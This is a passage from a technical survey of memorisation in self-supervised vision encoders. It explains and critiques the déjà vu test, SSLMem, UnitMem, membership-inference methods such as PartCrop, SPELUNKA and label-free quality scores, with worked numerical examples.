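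A larger λ reduces memorisation, which is surprising because it strengthens the requirement that the water crop match the swan. Meehan and colleagues don't explain this, so the following is conjecture. The variance and covariance terms help keep the embeddings of different photographs apart, and a larger λ gives those terms relatively less weight. The encoder could then satisfy the invariance term by placing all water and all waterbirds close together, without linking any particular patch of water to a particular bird. With a very small λ, little would pull the water and the swan together.

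A similar conjecture works for SimCLR. With 1,024 images in a batch, each view has 2,046 negatives. Suppose that they all stand at right angles to it and that its partner has similarity 0.5. The loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + 2046\, e^{-0.5/\tau}\right)$$

This comes to about 0.09 at τ = 0.05 and 4.3 at τ = 0.15, the default value that Meehan and colleagues used. At the lower temperature, a crop of water that is moderately similar to its swan already gives a loss near zero, so further training tightens the link very little. At a high temperature, the loss weights very similar and very different negatives almost equally. Training then does little to separate one patch of water from the water in other photographs, and any link it forms is more likely to be general. Memorisation would be strongest between these extremes.

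These results suggest that memorisation can be reduced simply by choosing a value outside the band. Some values may lower accuracy, though, because Chen and colleagues saw SimCLR's probe accuracy change by 4.7 points between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1. The λ results come from the smallest training set, so the best value may differ on larger ones.

### Discarding the projector

For VICReg, memorisation in the projector is largely harmless because users normally discard the projector. Meehan and colleagues ran the test on every layer from the backbone to the projector's output and found nearly all of the memorisation in the projector's last two layers. At the backbone, the target and reference models identified the object with about the same accuracy.

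The objection does not hold for SimCLR. Its backbone memorised about as much as its projector, or only slightly less according to the paper's main text. SimCLR's backbone also memorised markedly more than VICReg's, even though VICReg has the higher score at the projector. People use the backbone, and the table of methods above does not show which backbone memorised least.

Meehan and colleagues attribute the difference to projector length. The layers nearest the loss specialise most in the proxy task, and SimCLR's projector has fewer layers to absorb this specialisation. That is plausible, but the two methods also use different losses. Training both with the same projector would show which difference matters.

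Even a backbone with a low score can reveal its training pictures. Meehan and colleagues reconstructed objects from backbone embeddings without using the projector. This worked with the target model and failed with the reference model, so correlation is unlikely to explain the result. They conclude that withholding the projector may not protect the training data well enough.

*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, which defines memorisation differently, found that memorisation increases with depth, as the VICReg result would suggest. But it also found units with high memorisation of individual pictures throughout the encoder, so cutting off the last layers would leave many of them in place. Atypical pictures caused much more memorisation than ordinary ones, so an average over a dataset may understate the risk for an unusual photograph.

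### Fine-tuning and other remedies

Many users fine-tune the encoder instead of freezing it, continuing to train it on their own labelled task. This changes the weights and could erase what the encoder memorised. Meehan and colleagues took a VICReg encoder trained for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it for another 20 epochs to classify its own training images. The déjà vu score fell sharply in the first few epochs while validation accuracy rose. After 5 epochs the score began to climb, and by epoch 20 it was almost back to its original value.

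The return might come from the labels, if fine-tuning uses random crops and so teaches the network to give background crops the object's label. But this can't easily explain the whole effect, since a network trained with labels from the start scored only 8.9. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning on images the encoder has already memorised. Fine-tuning on different images would not renew the link between the old swan and its water, and the score might stay low.

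Stopping after 5 epochs looks attractive on these results, but a user would need the two-model test to know when to stop, because validation accuracy does not show the turning point.

Meehan and colleagues also discuss removing duplicates and training with differential privacy. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation in language models, but near-duplicate photographs, such as two pictures of one scene from different angles, are harder to find than repeated text. The usual algorithm for differential privacy has to cap each picture's influence on the weights separately, but many self-supervised methods mix pictures, either in the loss or in batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using statistics of the whole batch. For models trained on captioned pictures, Jayaraman and colleagues found that randomising the text reduced memorisation considerably with a moderate loss in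 performance, but this method doesn't apply to encoders trained on images alone, which have no captions.

### Why the probe's train-test gap can miss the link

Suppose an encoder has memorised that one patch of water belongs with one black swan. The usual calculation of the train-test gap proceeds as follows:

1. For the training accuracy, the program embeds the central part of the photograph, which includes the swan. A crop with only water plays no part.
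2. The swan's neck and plumage are usually enough for the probe to name the class. Its answer is right with or without the memorised link, so the link doesn't raise training accuracy.
3. For the held-out accuracy, the program embeds new photographs. The encoder has no memories of these, and the probe again relies on the visible object.
4. The memorised link has changed neither accuracy, so the gap stays the same.

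The link could still help when the object is hard to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder has memorised 10% of its training images and that the probe would classify 60% of those correctly without memorisation. Even if memorisation corrected every mistake on those images, it would fix only 4% of the training set and widen the gap by 4 percentage points. The real effect should be smaller, because the link connects the swan to a crop of water and need not alter the embedding of the whole image.

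The gap also has causes unrelated to what the encoder memorises. A linear probe from 2,048 numbers to 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights. That is about 20 weights per image with 100,000 labelled images, but only about 4 with 500,000, and more weights per image make it easier to fit each image's peculiarities. If the probe trains on the same images as the encoder, its own overfitting should shrink as the dataset grows. This probably explains much of the fall in the gap that Meehan and colleagues measured, and the gap would shrink this way even if the encoder memorised every image.

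Another reason standard scores miss memorisation in VICReg is that researchers usually attach the probe to the backbone, where the two-model test finds almost none. SimCLR's backbone does contain memorisation, so for SimCLR the explanation must lie in the inputs the probe receives.

Comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy is a sound way to look for memorisation, but whole pictures are the wrong input for detecting this kind. With background crops instead, the accuracy gap between training photographs and unseen ones would reveal the link, much as the two-model test does.

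### Label-free quality scores

Some newer scores need neither labels nor a probe. They measure only how the embeddings are spread out, and researchers use them to choose between encoders or between checkpoints from one training run.

*RankMe* (2022) estimates how many directions the embeddings really use. The program stacks the embeddings of N pictures as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values σ_i, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend in each direction. It divides each by their sum to get p_i, and the score is

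$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Two equal singular values give a score of 2. If one is three times the other, the score drops to about 1.75, because the embeddings use the second direction less.

α-ReQ looks at how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weakest. It fits the eigenvalues λ_i of the embeddings' covariance matrix to a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α). At α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found that encoders with α close to 1 tended to do better on later tasks.

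*LiDAR* (2023) also calculates an effective number of directions, but it first groups views of the same picture. It measures how the groups differ and discounts variation within each group, so directions that don't help with the proxy task count for little. In its tests, the score followed probe accuracy closely, while RankMe correlated poorly with accuracy for most models.

All of these papers judge their scores by performance on later tasks. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) does the same for seven scores, including RankMe and α-ReQ but not LiDAR, on 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances between close neighbours to estimate in how many independent ways the embeddings vary, was the most reliable score, but its reliability still depended on the architecture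 and the training objective.

No published study appears to have tested RankMe, α-ReQ or LiDAR against déjà vu memorisation. The formulas for RankMe and α-ReQ suggest that these two scores would detect it poorly. RankMe uses singular values and α-ReQ uses eigenvalues, and neither change when the rows of the embedding matrix are reordered. Two encoders that assign the same collection of vectors to different pictures therefore get identical scores, even if one places a patch of water near the swan from the same photo and the other places it near a submarine.

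Memorisation could well raise the LiDAR score, even though LiDAR depends on which views belong together. A memorised link makes the views of a training picture more alike, which is the goal of the proxy task. Comparing LiDAR scores on training pictures and new ones might reveal memorisation, though this is also untested.

These scores can also miss a simpler kind of failure. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small vision transformers on artificial images generated from three known quantities. The training method, LeJEPA, makes two views match while pushing the outputs towards a normal distribution. In nine of ten runs, the encoders learned the three quantities, then abruptly became worse at representing them, while the loss continued to trend downward and RankMe rose. Kakati then used each score to choose the best saved stage of training. In every declining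 run, choosing by loss or RankMe led to a stage at or after the start of the decline, and choosing by LiDAR did so in all but one. Typically, the chosen stage was no better than the last one.

Kakati's result comes from one image generator and one main training method, and a masked autoencoder trained on the same images did not decline. The result also concerns only lost information, because every epoch used newly generated images, so the encoders had no repeated pictures to memorise.

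## Tests that need no class labels

Label-free quality scores such as RankMe reveal little about what an encoder has memorised. The two-model test detects memorisation, but it needs boxes around the objects, class labels, a second encoder and a list of the images the first encoder trained on. Most photographs collected from the web have neither boxes nor class labels, and people who download an encoder often don't have a list of its training images.

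Several tests drop some of these requirements:

| Test | What it measures | Object boxes | Class labels | Second encoder | Known training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model test | Whether a background crop gives away the object | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Corner crops | The same, using a corner of the picture | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrieval and reconstruction | What a person can see in the pictures nearest to a crop | yes, or crops cut by hand | no | yes | yes |
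| SSLMem and LayerMem | How much training on an image draws its views together | no | no | yes | yes |
| UnitMem | Whether one unit responds mainly to one image | no | no | no | yes |
| PartCrop | Whether an image was in the training set | no | no | only if no training images are known | some, or a second encoder instead |
| SPELUNKA | Which things an image-text encoder associates with a word | no | no | no | no |

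The table leaves out the one-model test of Kokhlikyan and colleagues because it still uses labels, although it replaces the second encoder. Only the first three tests check for a link between a background and an object. The others have fewer requirements but measure something different.

### Corner crops

To test images without boxes, Meehan and colleagues used the lower left corner of each picture as the background crop. Objects tend to be near the centre, so the corner usually leaves them out. The rest of the two-model test is unchanged, and it still needs class labels for both the tested images and the public ones.

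The results followed the same trends with training time and dataset size, but showed somewhat less memorisation. Meehan and colleagues attribute this to corners that include part of the object. Suppose a square object sits at the centre of a square picture and is half as wide as the picture. A square corner crop 0.25 times the picture's width just misses the object, while one 0.4 times the width contains 9% of it. If that piece is a swan's tail, the reference model may recognise the swan without having trained on the photograph. The test then counts the image as correlated instead of memorised.

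The score could also be too high, because the target model trained on that swan and may recognise the tail when the reference model doesn't, even without any link to the water. The lower scores suggest that this error is the smaller of the two on ImageNet. Both errors should be larger on cluttered scenes like those in COCO, where a corner often contains a separate object.

### Retrieval and reconstruction

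Instead of using labels, a person can look at the public pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of a background crop. In the dam example, anyone can see that the target model's neighbours for the water crop are dams and the reference model's are not. A person can also notice details that the labels leave out, such as a badger's species.

RCDM reconstructs a single picture from the neighbours' average embedding. It needs the embedding of a whole photograph, which someone with only a patch of water doesn't have, so the average serves as an estimate. Meehan and colleagues had to train a separate RCDM for each encoder, because two encoders give the same picture different embeddings.

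RCDM can fill in plausible details that the embedding doesn't contain, so a sharp reconstruction can be misleading. A detail is evidence of memorisation only if it matches the original photograph and doesn't appear when the reference model is used. A failed reconstruction is weak evidence of privacy, because the method depends on what the public pictures show. If none of them shows a certain person, their average can at best resemble that person.

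How the examples were chosen also matters. To find the dam examples, Meehan and colleagues ranked ImageNet's classes by how much more accurate the target model was than the reference model. They passed over classes with many human faces, such as basketball, bobsled and tench, a fish often pictured in a fisherman's hands. They favoured classes with at least ten clear cases each of memorisation and correlation. Within the chosen classes, they selected images by a fixed rule based on the two models' confidence.

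Choosing the badger examples involved more judgement. Meehan and colleagues looked through the 40 badger images on which the target model was most confident, searched for a visible feature that ImageNet doesn't label, and picked two images of each species. Suppose each crop's neighbours all belonged to one species, but that species was unrelated to the one in the photograph. If both species were equally common, about 20 of the 40 images would still match by chance, and four matches would be easy to find. The reference model's neighbours were not consistently badgers, which supports the claim that the target model memorised the class. To show that it also memorised the species, one would have to count matches over all 40 images or over a random sample of crops.

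### How SSLMem works

Looking at pictures is too slow for thousands of images. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues proposed a numerical score, SSLMem, in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*. It uses the fact that training draws the views of a picture together. For an encoder f and an image x, the alignment loss is the average distance between the embeddings of two random views x′ and x″:

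$$L(f,x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\; d\big(f(x'),f(x'')\big)$$

A low alignment loss doesn't prove memorisation. Every crop of a clear sky looks much the same, so almost any encoder will give the crops similar embeddings. SSLMem therefore compares encoders f that trained on the image with encoders g that trained without it:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_g\, L(g,x) - \mathbb{E}_f\, L(f,x)$$

This is Feldman's leave-one-out comparison with distances in place of labels. Suppose the views of a swan photograph are 0.9 apart on average with g and 0.5 apart with f, a difference of 0.4. For a picture of clear sky, the distances might be 0.22 and 0.20, a difference of 0.02. The sky's views are closer together than the swan's in both encoders, but training on the sky picture hardly changed the distance between them.

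Wang and colleagues then divide each difference by the range of differences among the tested images. If the differences run from −0.1 to 0.7, the swan's difference of 0.4 becomes a score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. One extreme image can therefore change the scores of all the others.

For CIFAR-10, f and g trained on the same 40,000 images. Only f trained on the 5,000 candidate images, and only g trained on a different 5,000. For ImageNet, the encoders shared 85,000 images and each had 5,000 of its own, so each trained on about 7% of the full dataset. Wang and colleagues estimated the distances from five random augmentations per image and repeated each experiment three times.

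Meehan and colleagues' two encoders shared only some of their training images, if any. Wang and colleagues argue that when two training sets share no images, it is hard to attribute a difference between the encoders to any single image. They also tried leaving the candidates out of g's training without replacing them, but the smaller training set made g's alignment worse in general, which would have inflated the scores. The amount of overlap made little difference to the scores. SimCLR's average score on CIFAR-10 was 0.325 with 35,000 shared images, 0.339 with 40,000 and 0.337 with 42,500.

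Wang and colleagues checked the score on four groups of CIFAR-10 images, using a masked autoencoder:

| Images | f trained on them | g trained on them | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | yes | no | 0.307 |
| Images for g only | no | yes | −0.312 |
| Shared images | yes | yes | −0.001 |
| Test images | no | no | 0.100 |

The score for the test images should be zero. The paper describes it as around zero, but its own statistical test shows that it is clearly higher. If f aligned all unseen images better than g, the candidates' score would be too high and the score for g's own images too close to zero. Those two scores are almost equal in size, so this is unlikely, and the average for the candidates looks reliable. But the test images reached 0.1 without any memorisation, so a score of that size for one photograph is little evidence that it was memorised.

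### SSLMem scores across training methods

The table gives the average scores for the candidates and the linear probe accuracy on the same dataset.

| Method | Encoder | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Probe (%) | SSLMem, ImageNet | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | vision transformer | 0.307 | 67.4 | 0.271 | 60.4 |
| DINO | vision transformer | 0.334 | 76.1 | 0.309 | 68.2 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 0.327 | 75.4 | 0.311 | 68.4 |
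| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 0.339 | 77.1 | 0.301 | 66.1 |

VICReg scored 0.334 on CIFAR-10 and 0.311 on ImageNet. The masked autoencoder had the lowest score on each dataset, but the differences among the other methods were mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Meehan and colleagues found much larger differences with their test, where VICReg's déjà vu score was more than three times SimCLR's.

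Scores on both tests rise with longer training and larger networks. SSLMem kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, and with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 it was 0.315 for a ResNet-18, 0.339 for a ResNet-50 and 0.350 for a wider version. Atypical images, such as an oddly shaped car, had higher scores than ordinary ones.

The déjà vu test and SSLMem give conflicting results for training with labels. Such training produced one of the lowest déjà vu scores, but on SSLMem, a ResNet-50 trained with labels on CIFAR-10 scored 0.398 after 100 epochs, compared with 0.314 for DINO. The datasets differ, but the two tests may also detect different things.

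### Whether memorisation helps with later tasks

Wang and colleagues claim that encoders need memorisation to do well on later tasks. To test this, they trained masked autoencoders, measured SSLMem, and removed the most memorised images from the training set. They trained new encoders on what remained and compared them with encoders trained after removing the same number of random images. For ImageNet, the results were:

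| Later task | No images removed | 10,000 most memorised removed | 10,000 random removed | 20,000 most memorised removed | 20,000 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes (%) | 68.2 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| Types of food (%) | 59.0 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| Types of flower (%) | 60.1 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| Segmentation (overlap with true outlines, %) | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
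| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

The first three rows are linear probe accuracies, and the last two come from encoders fine-tuned on the later task. The starting accuracy of 68.2% doesn't match the 60.4% that the same paper reports elsewhere for this method and network, so the figures are comparable only within the table.

Removing memorised images did more harm than removing random ones in every comparison. The same happened on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, including when the later task used a different dataset from the one used to train the encoder. So the images that an encoder memorises most are valuable for training it.

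This doesn't prove that memorising them is what makes them valuable. The most memorised images tend to be atypical, so removing them also takes more variety out of the training set than removing random ones. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to limit memorisation while keeping all the images. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a term with weight w to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{SSL}} - w\;\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\, d\big(f(x'),f(x'')\big)$$

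The minus sign rewards the encoder for giving views of the same picture dissimilar embeddings. A larger w lowered both memorisation and accuracy. But an encoder that can't give two views of a dog similar embeddings will be worse at recognising new dogs, so accuracy could fall even if memorisation didn't contribute to it.

Differential privacy has a similar problem, because the noise it adds to training interferes with all learning. At ε = 20, the masked autoencoder's SSLMem fell from 0.307 to 0.182 and its accuracy from 69.4% to 54.2%. At ε = 8, they fell to 0.107 and 33.7%.

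The claim fits Feldman's argument about rare pictures, but it does not necessarily hold for déjà vu memorisation. Meehan and colleagues reduced this kind of memorisation considerably in VICReg with little effect on probe accuracy.

### Memorisation in layers and units

*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* applies SSLMem to the output of each layer. LayerMem is the average over n training images, where f^l and g^l are the two encoders up to layer l:

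$$\text{LayerMem}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{L(g^l,x_i)-L(f^l,x_i)}{L(g^l,x_i)+L(f^l,x_i)}$$

With the new denominator, an image's score no longer depends on the other images. The swan photograph above would score 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, instead of 0.5, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

With SimCLR and a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the LayerMem memorisation score rose from 0.091 at the first convolutional layer to 0.308 at the eighth. Each layer added about 0.03, so no single layer accounted for the rise. For the 50 most memorised images the score rose from 0.144 to 0.817, while for the 50 least memorised it never exceeded 0.09. In a masked autoencoder with a small vision transformer, the fully connected layers added more memorisation than the attention layers (0.022 compared with 0.010 in the last block).

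UnitMem looks at single units, meaning one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. It averages a unit's activation over random views of each training image, takes the image with the highest average, and compares it with the mean for all the others:

$$\text{UnitMem}(u) = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

If a unit's activation is 0.9 for one photograph and 0.1 on average for the rest, its UnitMem is 0.8. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned individual units on a single picture, and the units' scores rose as expected. They also found that most units in a SimCLR encoder were more selective for single images than for classes, while most units in the deeper layers of a network trained with labels were more selective for classes.

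UnitMem doesn't need a second encoder, but without one it can't separate memorisation from general knowledge. A unit that detects stripes would score high on a set of pictures with only one zebra, even if the encoder had learned about stripes from other pictures. Calculating the score on pictures outside the training set would show how high it gets without memorisation.

The same ambiguity affects a pruning experiment on CIFAR-10. Switching off the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem lowered probe accuracy from 70.4% to 49.2%. Accuracy was 56.8% after switching off random units and 62.6% after switching off the units with the lowest UnitMem. The researchers had expected this result because they consider memorisation necessary for later tasks. But it would also occur if the units that respond strongly to a few distinctive pictures were the most informative.

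### What SSLMem and the déjà vu test each miss

Wang and colleagues object that the déjà vu test needs labelled public pictures from the same distribution as the training set, relies on cropping, which not every training method uses, and assumes that each picture has one class. The need for labels is a limitation for web images. The single-class assumption is also a limitation, although Jayaraman and colleagues extended the test to several objects for captioned pictures. The objection to cropping is weaker, because a tester can crop any picture, however the encoder was trained. A masked autoencoder might also link water with a swan.

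They also ran both tests on the same types of encoder. The déjà vu test classed 27.4% of the CIFAR-10 images as memorised for the masked autoencoder, 25.5% for DINO and 25.2% for VICReg. On ImageNet the shares were 21.3%, 20.1% and 20.6%. The masked autoencoder ranked highest for memorisation on this test but lowest on SSLMem. Its lead on the déjà vu test was only about 1 or 2 percentage points, with standard deviations of up to 1.5, although the paper calls its figures much higher.

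Wang and colleagues suggest that hiding most of a picture creates a strong correlation between background and object, which the déjà vu test detects. The reference model should correct for such correlations. But they describe the test as marking an image as memorised when the crop's neighbours agree on a label, without mentioning the reference model. If the experiment also omitted it, the percentages reflect both correlation and memorisation.

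SSLMem has a more basic limitation as a test for shortcut associations, which is that it averages over random pairs of views, so a high score doesn't show which parts of the picture the encoder has associated. The encoder may have linked the swan to the water or the swan's head to its wing, or it may just have learned to ignore changes of colour in that photograph.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the SSLMem score can be high without any link between parts. SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.322 with cropping as its only augmentation and 0.319 with random noise instead. Noise leaves the whole picture in every view, so the training never matches a view of the object with a view of only the background. If SSLMem mainly measured links between object and background, it should have fallen by much more.

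A tester could make the formula more specific by using a background crop and an object crop instead of random views, and then measuring how much closer the water is to the swan in f than in g. This would need bounding boxes but no class labels. The tester would also have to check the distance from the water to other objects, because f might place that water closer to everything.

### Membership inference from crops

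Membership inference tests only whether an image was in the training set. *EncoderMI* (2021) makes several random views of an image and calculates the similarity between every pair of embeddings. A small classifier then uses these similarities to predict whether the encoder was trained on the image. The method is similar to SSLMem, but it uses a classifier trained on other images instead of a comparison with g.

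Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, object that EncoderMI's tester has to know how the encoder was trained, including its augmentations. They also found that it fails on encoders trained by masked prediction. Their method, PartCrop, which first appeared in 2024, uses crops without requiring knowledge of the training method:

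1. The tester takes 128 random crops from the image, each covering 8% to 20% of its area, and computes one vector for each.
2. The tester passes the whole image through the encoder and keeps the grid of output vectors, one for each location.
3. The tester compares each crop's vector with the vectors at all locations.
4. A small classifier uses the pattern of responses to decide whether the image was in the training set.

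Zhu and colleagues cut out a chair's seat and a dog's muzzle by hand, compared each with every location in its picture, and sorted the similarities from highest to lowest. The signal is how steeply the resulting curve falls. With a masked autoencoder, DINO and MoCo, the curves generally fell more steeply for training images than for test images. The encoders represented a part more distinctly if they had trained on the picture.

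A link between background and object would give a different signal. If an encoder had associated a patch of water with a swan, the water crop might also match the locations that show the swan, which would flatten the curve. PartCrop can therefore detect that an encoder retains a trace of a photograph, but that trace may be unrelated to any shortcut association.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* suggests that this sensitivity to parts arises because, in contrastive training, the encoder represents the visible part of an object and the projector fills in the whole. This would also explain why Meehan and colleagues found most of VICReg's memorisation in the projector, although VICReg isn't strictly a contrastive method.

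PartCrop's classifier needs training examples. In one setting, the tester knows some of the encoder's training images and some images from outside that set. In the other, the tester knows neither, and produces the examples with a separate encoder trained on public pictures. The tester also needs the encoder's full grid of outputs, so the test would not work on a service that returns only one vector per picture. Zhu and colleagues report that stopping training early, using differential privacy and narrowing the range of crop sizes during training all work as defences.

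### SPELUNKA

Membership inference gives a yes or no answer for each image but doesn't identify what the encoder has linked. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic captions to name associations. Its method applies to image-text encoders such as CLIP and looks for associations across many pictures.

A tester starts with a set of pictures and a query such as "person". One model writes a caption for every picture, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from it, such as "smiling" or "black shirt". The encoder being tested then ranks the pictures by how well they match the query. For each extracted item e, the score is its share in the k top-ranked pictures minus its share in the whole set:

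$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

If 30% of all pictures show someone smiling but 42% of the top-ranked ones do, the score for smiling is +12 points. Parent and colleagues report an item only if its score stays on the same side of zero in 95% of repeated random samples.

For the query "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the encoder AIMv2 ranked some groups much higher than others. Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. Parent and colleagues compared such findings with results from UTKFace, a second face collection, and found the same direction in 14 of 15 cases. This suggests that the associations come from the encoders and not only from one set of pictures.

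The captions may contain errors. Parent and colleagues prove that these don't reverse the direction of a score as long as the captioner mentions an item more often when it is present than when it is absent. If α and β are the probabilities of a mention in these two cases, the expected score is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

This assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest, which may not hold. Suppose half of the pictures in both groups show a smile and the captioner never mentions a smile that isn't there. If the top-ranked pictures are clearer, the captioner might mention 90% of the smiles in them but only 70% in the whole set. Smiles would then appear in the captions of 45% of the top-ranked pictures and 35% of the whole set, and the method would show a 10-point association that doesn't exist.

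Some of the other checks are also weaker than they look. On Waterbirds, the method extracted frequent items such as "water" and "trees", and the paper presents this as recovering the known link between birds and backgrounds. The frequencies show only that the captions mention the backgrounds, not that the encoder associates water with waterbirds.

Another test measured how well the extracted items predict which pictures the encoder ranks in the top 5%. With 16 items, the average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was better than the four baselines Parent and colleagues adapted from earlier methods. However, the prediction used the same encoder's similarity between each picture and the item's name. The result shows that the items help explain the ranking, but not that the associations are spurious. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to judge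 which associations are harmful.

An encoder trained only on images can rank pictures by their similarity to a background crop, though not by a written query. A tester could caption the public pictures nearest to the crop and check whether "badger" appears more often in those captions than in captions for the whole collection. This would describe in words what the crop retrieves, without using class labels. To distinguish memorisation from correlation, the tester would still need to run the same crop through an encoder that had never trained on the photograph.

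## What released encoders show

People who download an encoder rarely have a second one trained on similar pictures but without the photograph they want to test. They can't easily make one for ImageNet encoders either, because the released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO used the whole training set, and the validation set of about 50,000 pictures is too small to train a comparable encoder. At NeurIPS in December 2024, Kokhlikyan and colleagues presented a one-model test that keeps the target encoder but replaces the reference encoder with a simpler classifier. A tester trains this classifier once and can reuse it for every encoder trained on the same dataset.

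### The one-model test

Kokhlikyan and colleagues' definition of memorisation depends only on which object is most likely for each background, given the correlations in the data. The two-model test estimates this with a second encoder, but a classifier trained only to predict the object from the background can also estimate it.

The test divides ImageNet's training pictures into three sets that don't overlap:

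- 300,000 pictures, 300 per class, train the reference classifier.
- Another 300,000 are the pictures tested for memorisation.
- A further 500,000 serve as public pictures, among which the tester finds the nearest neighbours of each background crop.

The tester scores the target encoder as in the two-model test, while the reference classifier makes its prediction directly from the crop. The first two sets need to be separate because a classifier can also memorise. If it had been trained on the swan photograph, it might predict the swan from the water, and the tester would mistake a memorised link for a correlation.

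The first two sets contain 600,000 pictures, but according to Meehan and colleagues only 456,567 ImageNet training pictures have boxes around their objects. Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't explain how they cropped the rest, or whether they skipped them.

They tried two kinds of reference classifier. The first is a ResNet-50 trained on background crops, with the object's class as the label. Training it took one machine with eight GPUs, but on a large dataset this can take as much compute as training a second encoder.

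The second is a naive Bayes classifier, which mostly involves counting. A separate program, Grounded-SAM, tags each background crop with words such as "stove" and gives each tag a confidence. The tester keeps the few most confident tags, then counts how often each one appears in all background crops and in the crops from each class. For a new crop v with detected tags o_k, the estimated probability of class t is

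$$P(t\mid v) = P(t)\prod_k \frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

Each fraction shows how much more common a tag is behind that object than behind objects in general.

One of Kokhlikyan and colleagues' examples is a microwave, which the classifiers learn to expect when the background shows a kitchen and a stove. They give no probabilities, so the following numbers are invented. With 1,000 equally common classes, P(t) is 0.001. Suppose "kitchen" appears in 2% of all background crops but in 50% of those from microwave pictures, a ratio of 25. "Stove" appears in 0.5% of all crops and 15% of microwave crops, a ratio of 30. The estimate for a microwave is then

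$$0.001 \times 25 \times 30 = 0.75$$

If the two tags appear in 40% and 6% of crops from refrigerator pictures, the ratios are 20 and 12, and the estimate is 0.24. The classifier therefore predicts a microwave. If the picture contains one and the target encoder also predicts it, the test attributes the encoder's correct prediction to correlation.

The formula treats the tags as independent, although kitchens and stoves go together. If every crop with a stove also has the kitchen tag, "kitchen" adds no information, and the correct probabilities are 3% for a microwave and 1.2% for a refrigerator. The classifier still ranks the microwave first, but it is far too confident. This does little harm to the overall score but can distort the score for the most confident 20%. Also, if a rare tag never appears in the 300 training crops of a class, its fraction is zero, which rules out that class however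 well the other tags fit.

### How well the substitutes work

Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared their classifiers with reference encoders trained by VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO. The ResNet-50 and a naive Bayes classifier with two tags predicted objects from their backgrounds about as accurately as the VICReg and Barlow Twins encoders, although all four had low accuracy. The same five classes were the most predictable from their backgrounds for nearest neighbours, the ResNet-50 and naive Bayes with 20 tags.

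On individual pictures, however, the classifiers agreed with the encoders only about 40% of the time, about as often as the encoders agreed with one another. Kokhlikyan and colleagues then checked how often each classifier named the right object in pictures where all three reference encoders had done so. The figures are percentages.

| Reference classifier | All shared pictures | "Top-20" | "Top-5" | "Top-1" |
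|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 1 tag | 32.0 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 13.5 |
| Naive Bayes, 2 tags | 45.3 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 35.1 |
| Naive Bayes, 5 tags | 54.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Naive Bayes, 20 tags | 59.3 | 69.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 86.5 |

The paper's main text cites the 86% but doesn't define "top-1", which could mean the class with the most correlated pictures or the most confident 1% of guesses. All five values in that column match whole numbers of pictures out of 37 (5, 13, 28, 29 and 32), so the column may be based on only 37 pictures. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% runs from about 72% to 94%, and the ResNet-50 beats naive Bayes with 20 tags by three pictures. The 58% is a better summary because it covers all the shared pictures.

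The ResNet-50 therefore misses 42% of the correlations that three encoders all found. If a target encoder also finds them, the test counts them as memorised. The totals are similar because the ResNet-50 also finds correlations that the encoders miss. Using several references would reduce this error, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test. In their examples of memorised pictures, both the ResNet-50 and naive Bayes predict the wrong object.

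The score also depends on the reference. Giving naive Bayes more tags makes it more accurate, which lowers the déjà vu score of every encoder tested against it. Scores from the one-model test are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference.

The two-model test has less of this problem because it reads both encoders through their nearest neighbours, so weaknesses of that method affect both and largely cancel. They don't cancel in the one-model test, which compares an encoder's neighbours with a classifier. Suppose an encoder has memorised nothing and its neighbours give the right object for 12% of backgrounds. Its score should be zero, but it is −2 points with a classifier that gets 14% right and +3 points with one that gets 9% right.

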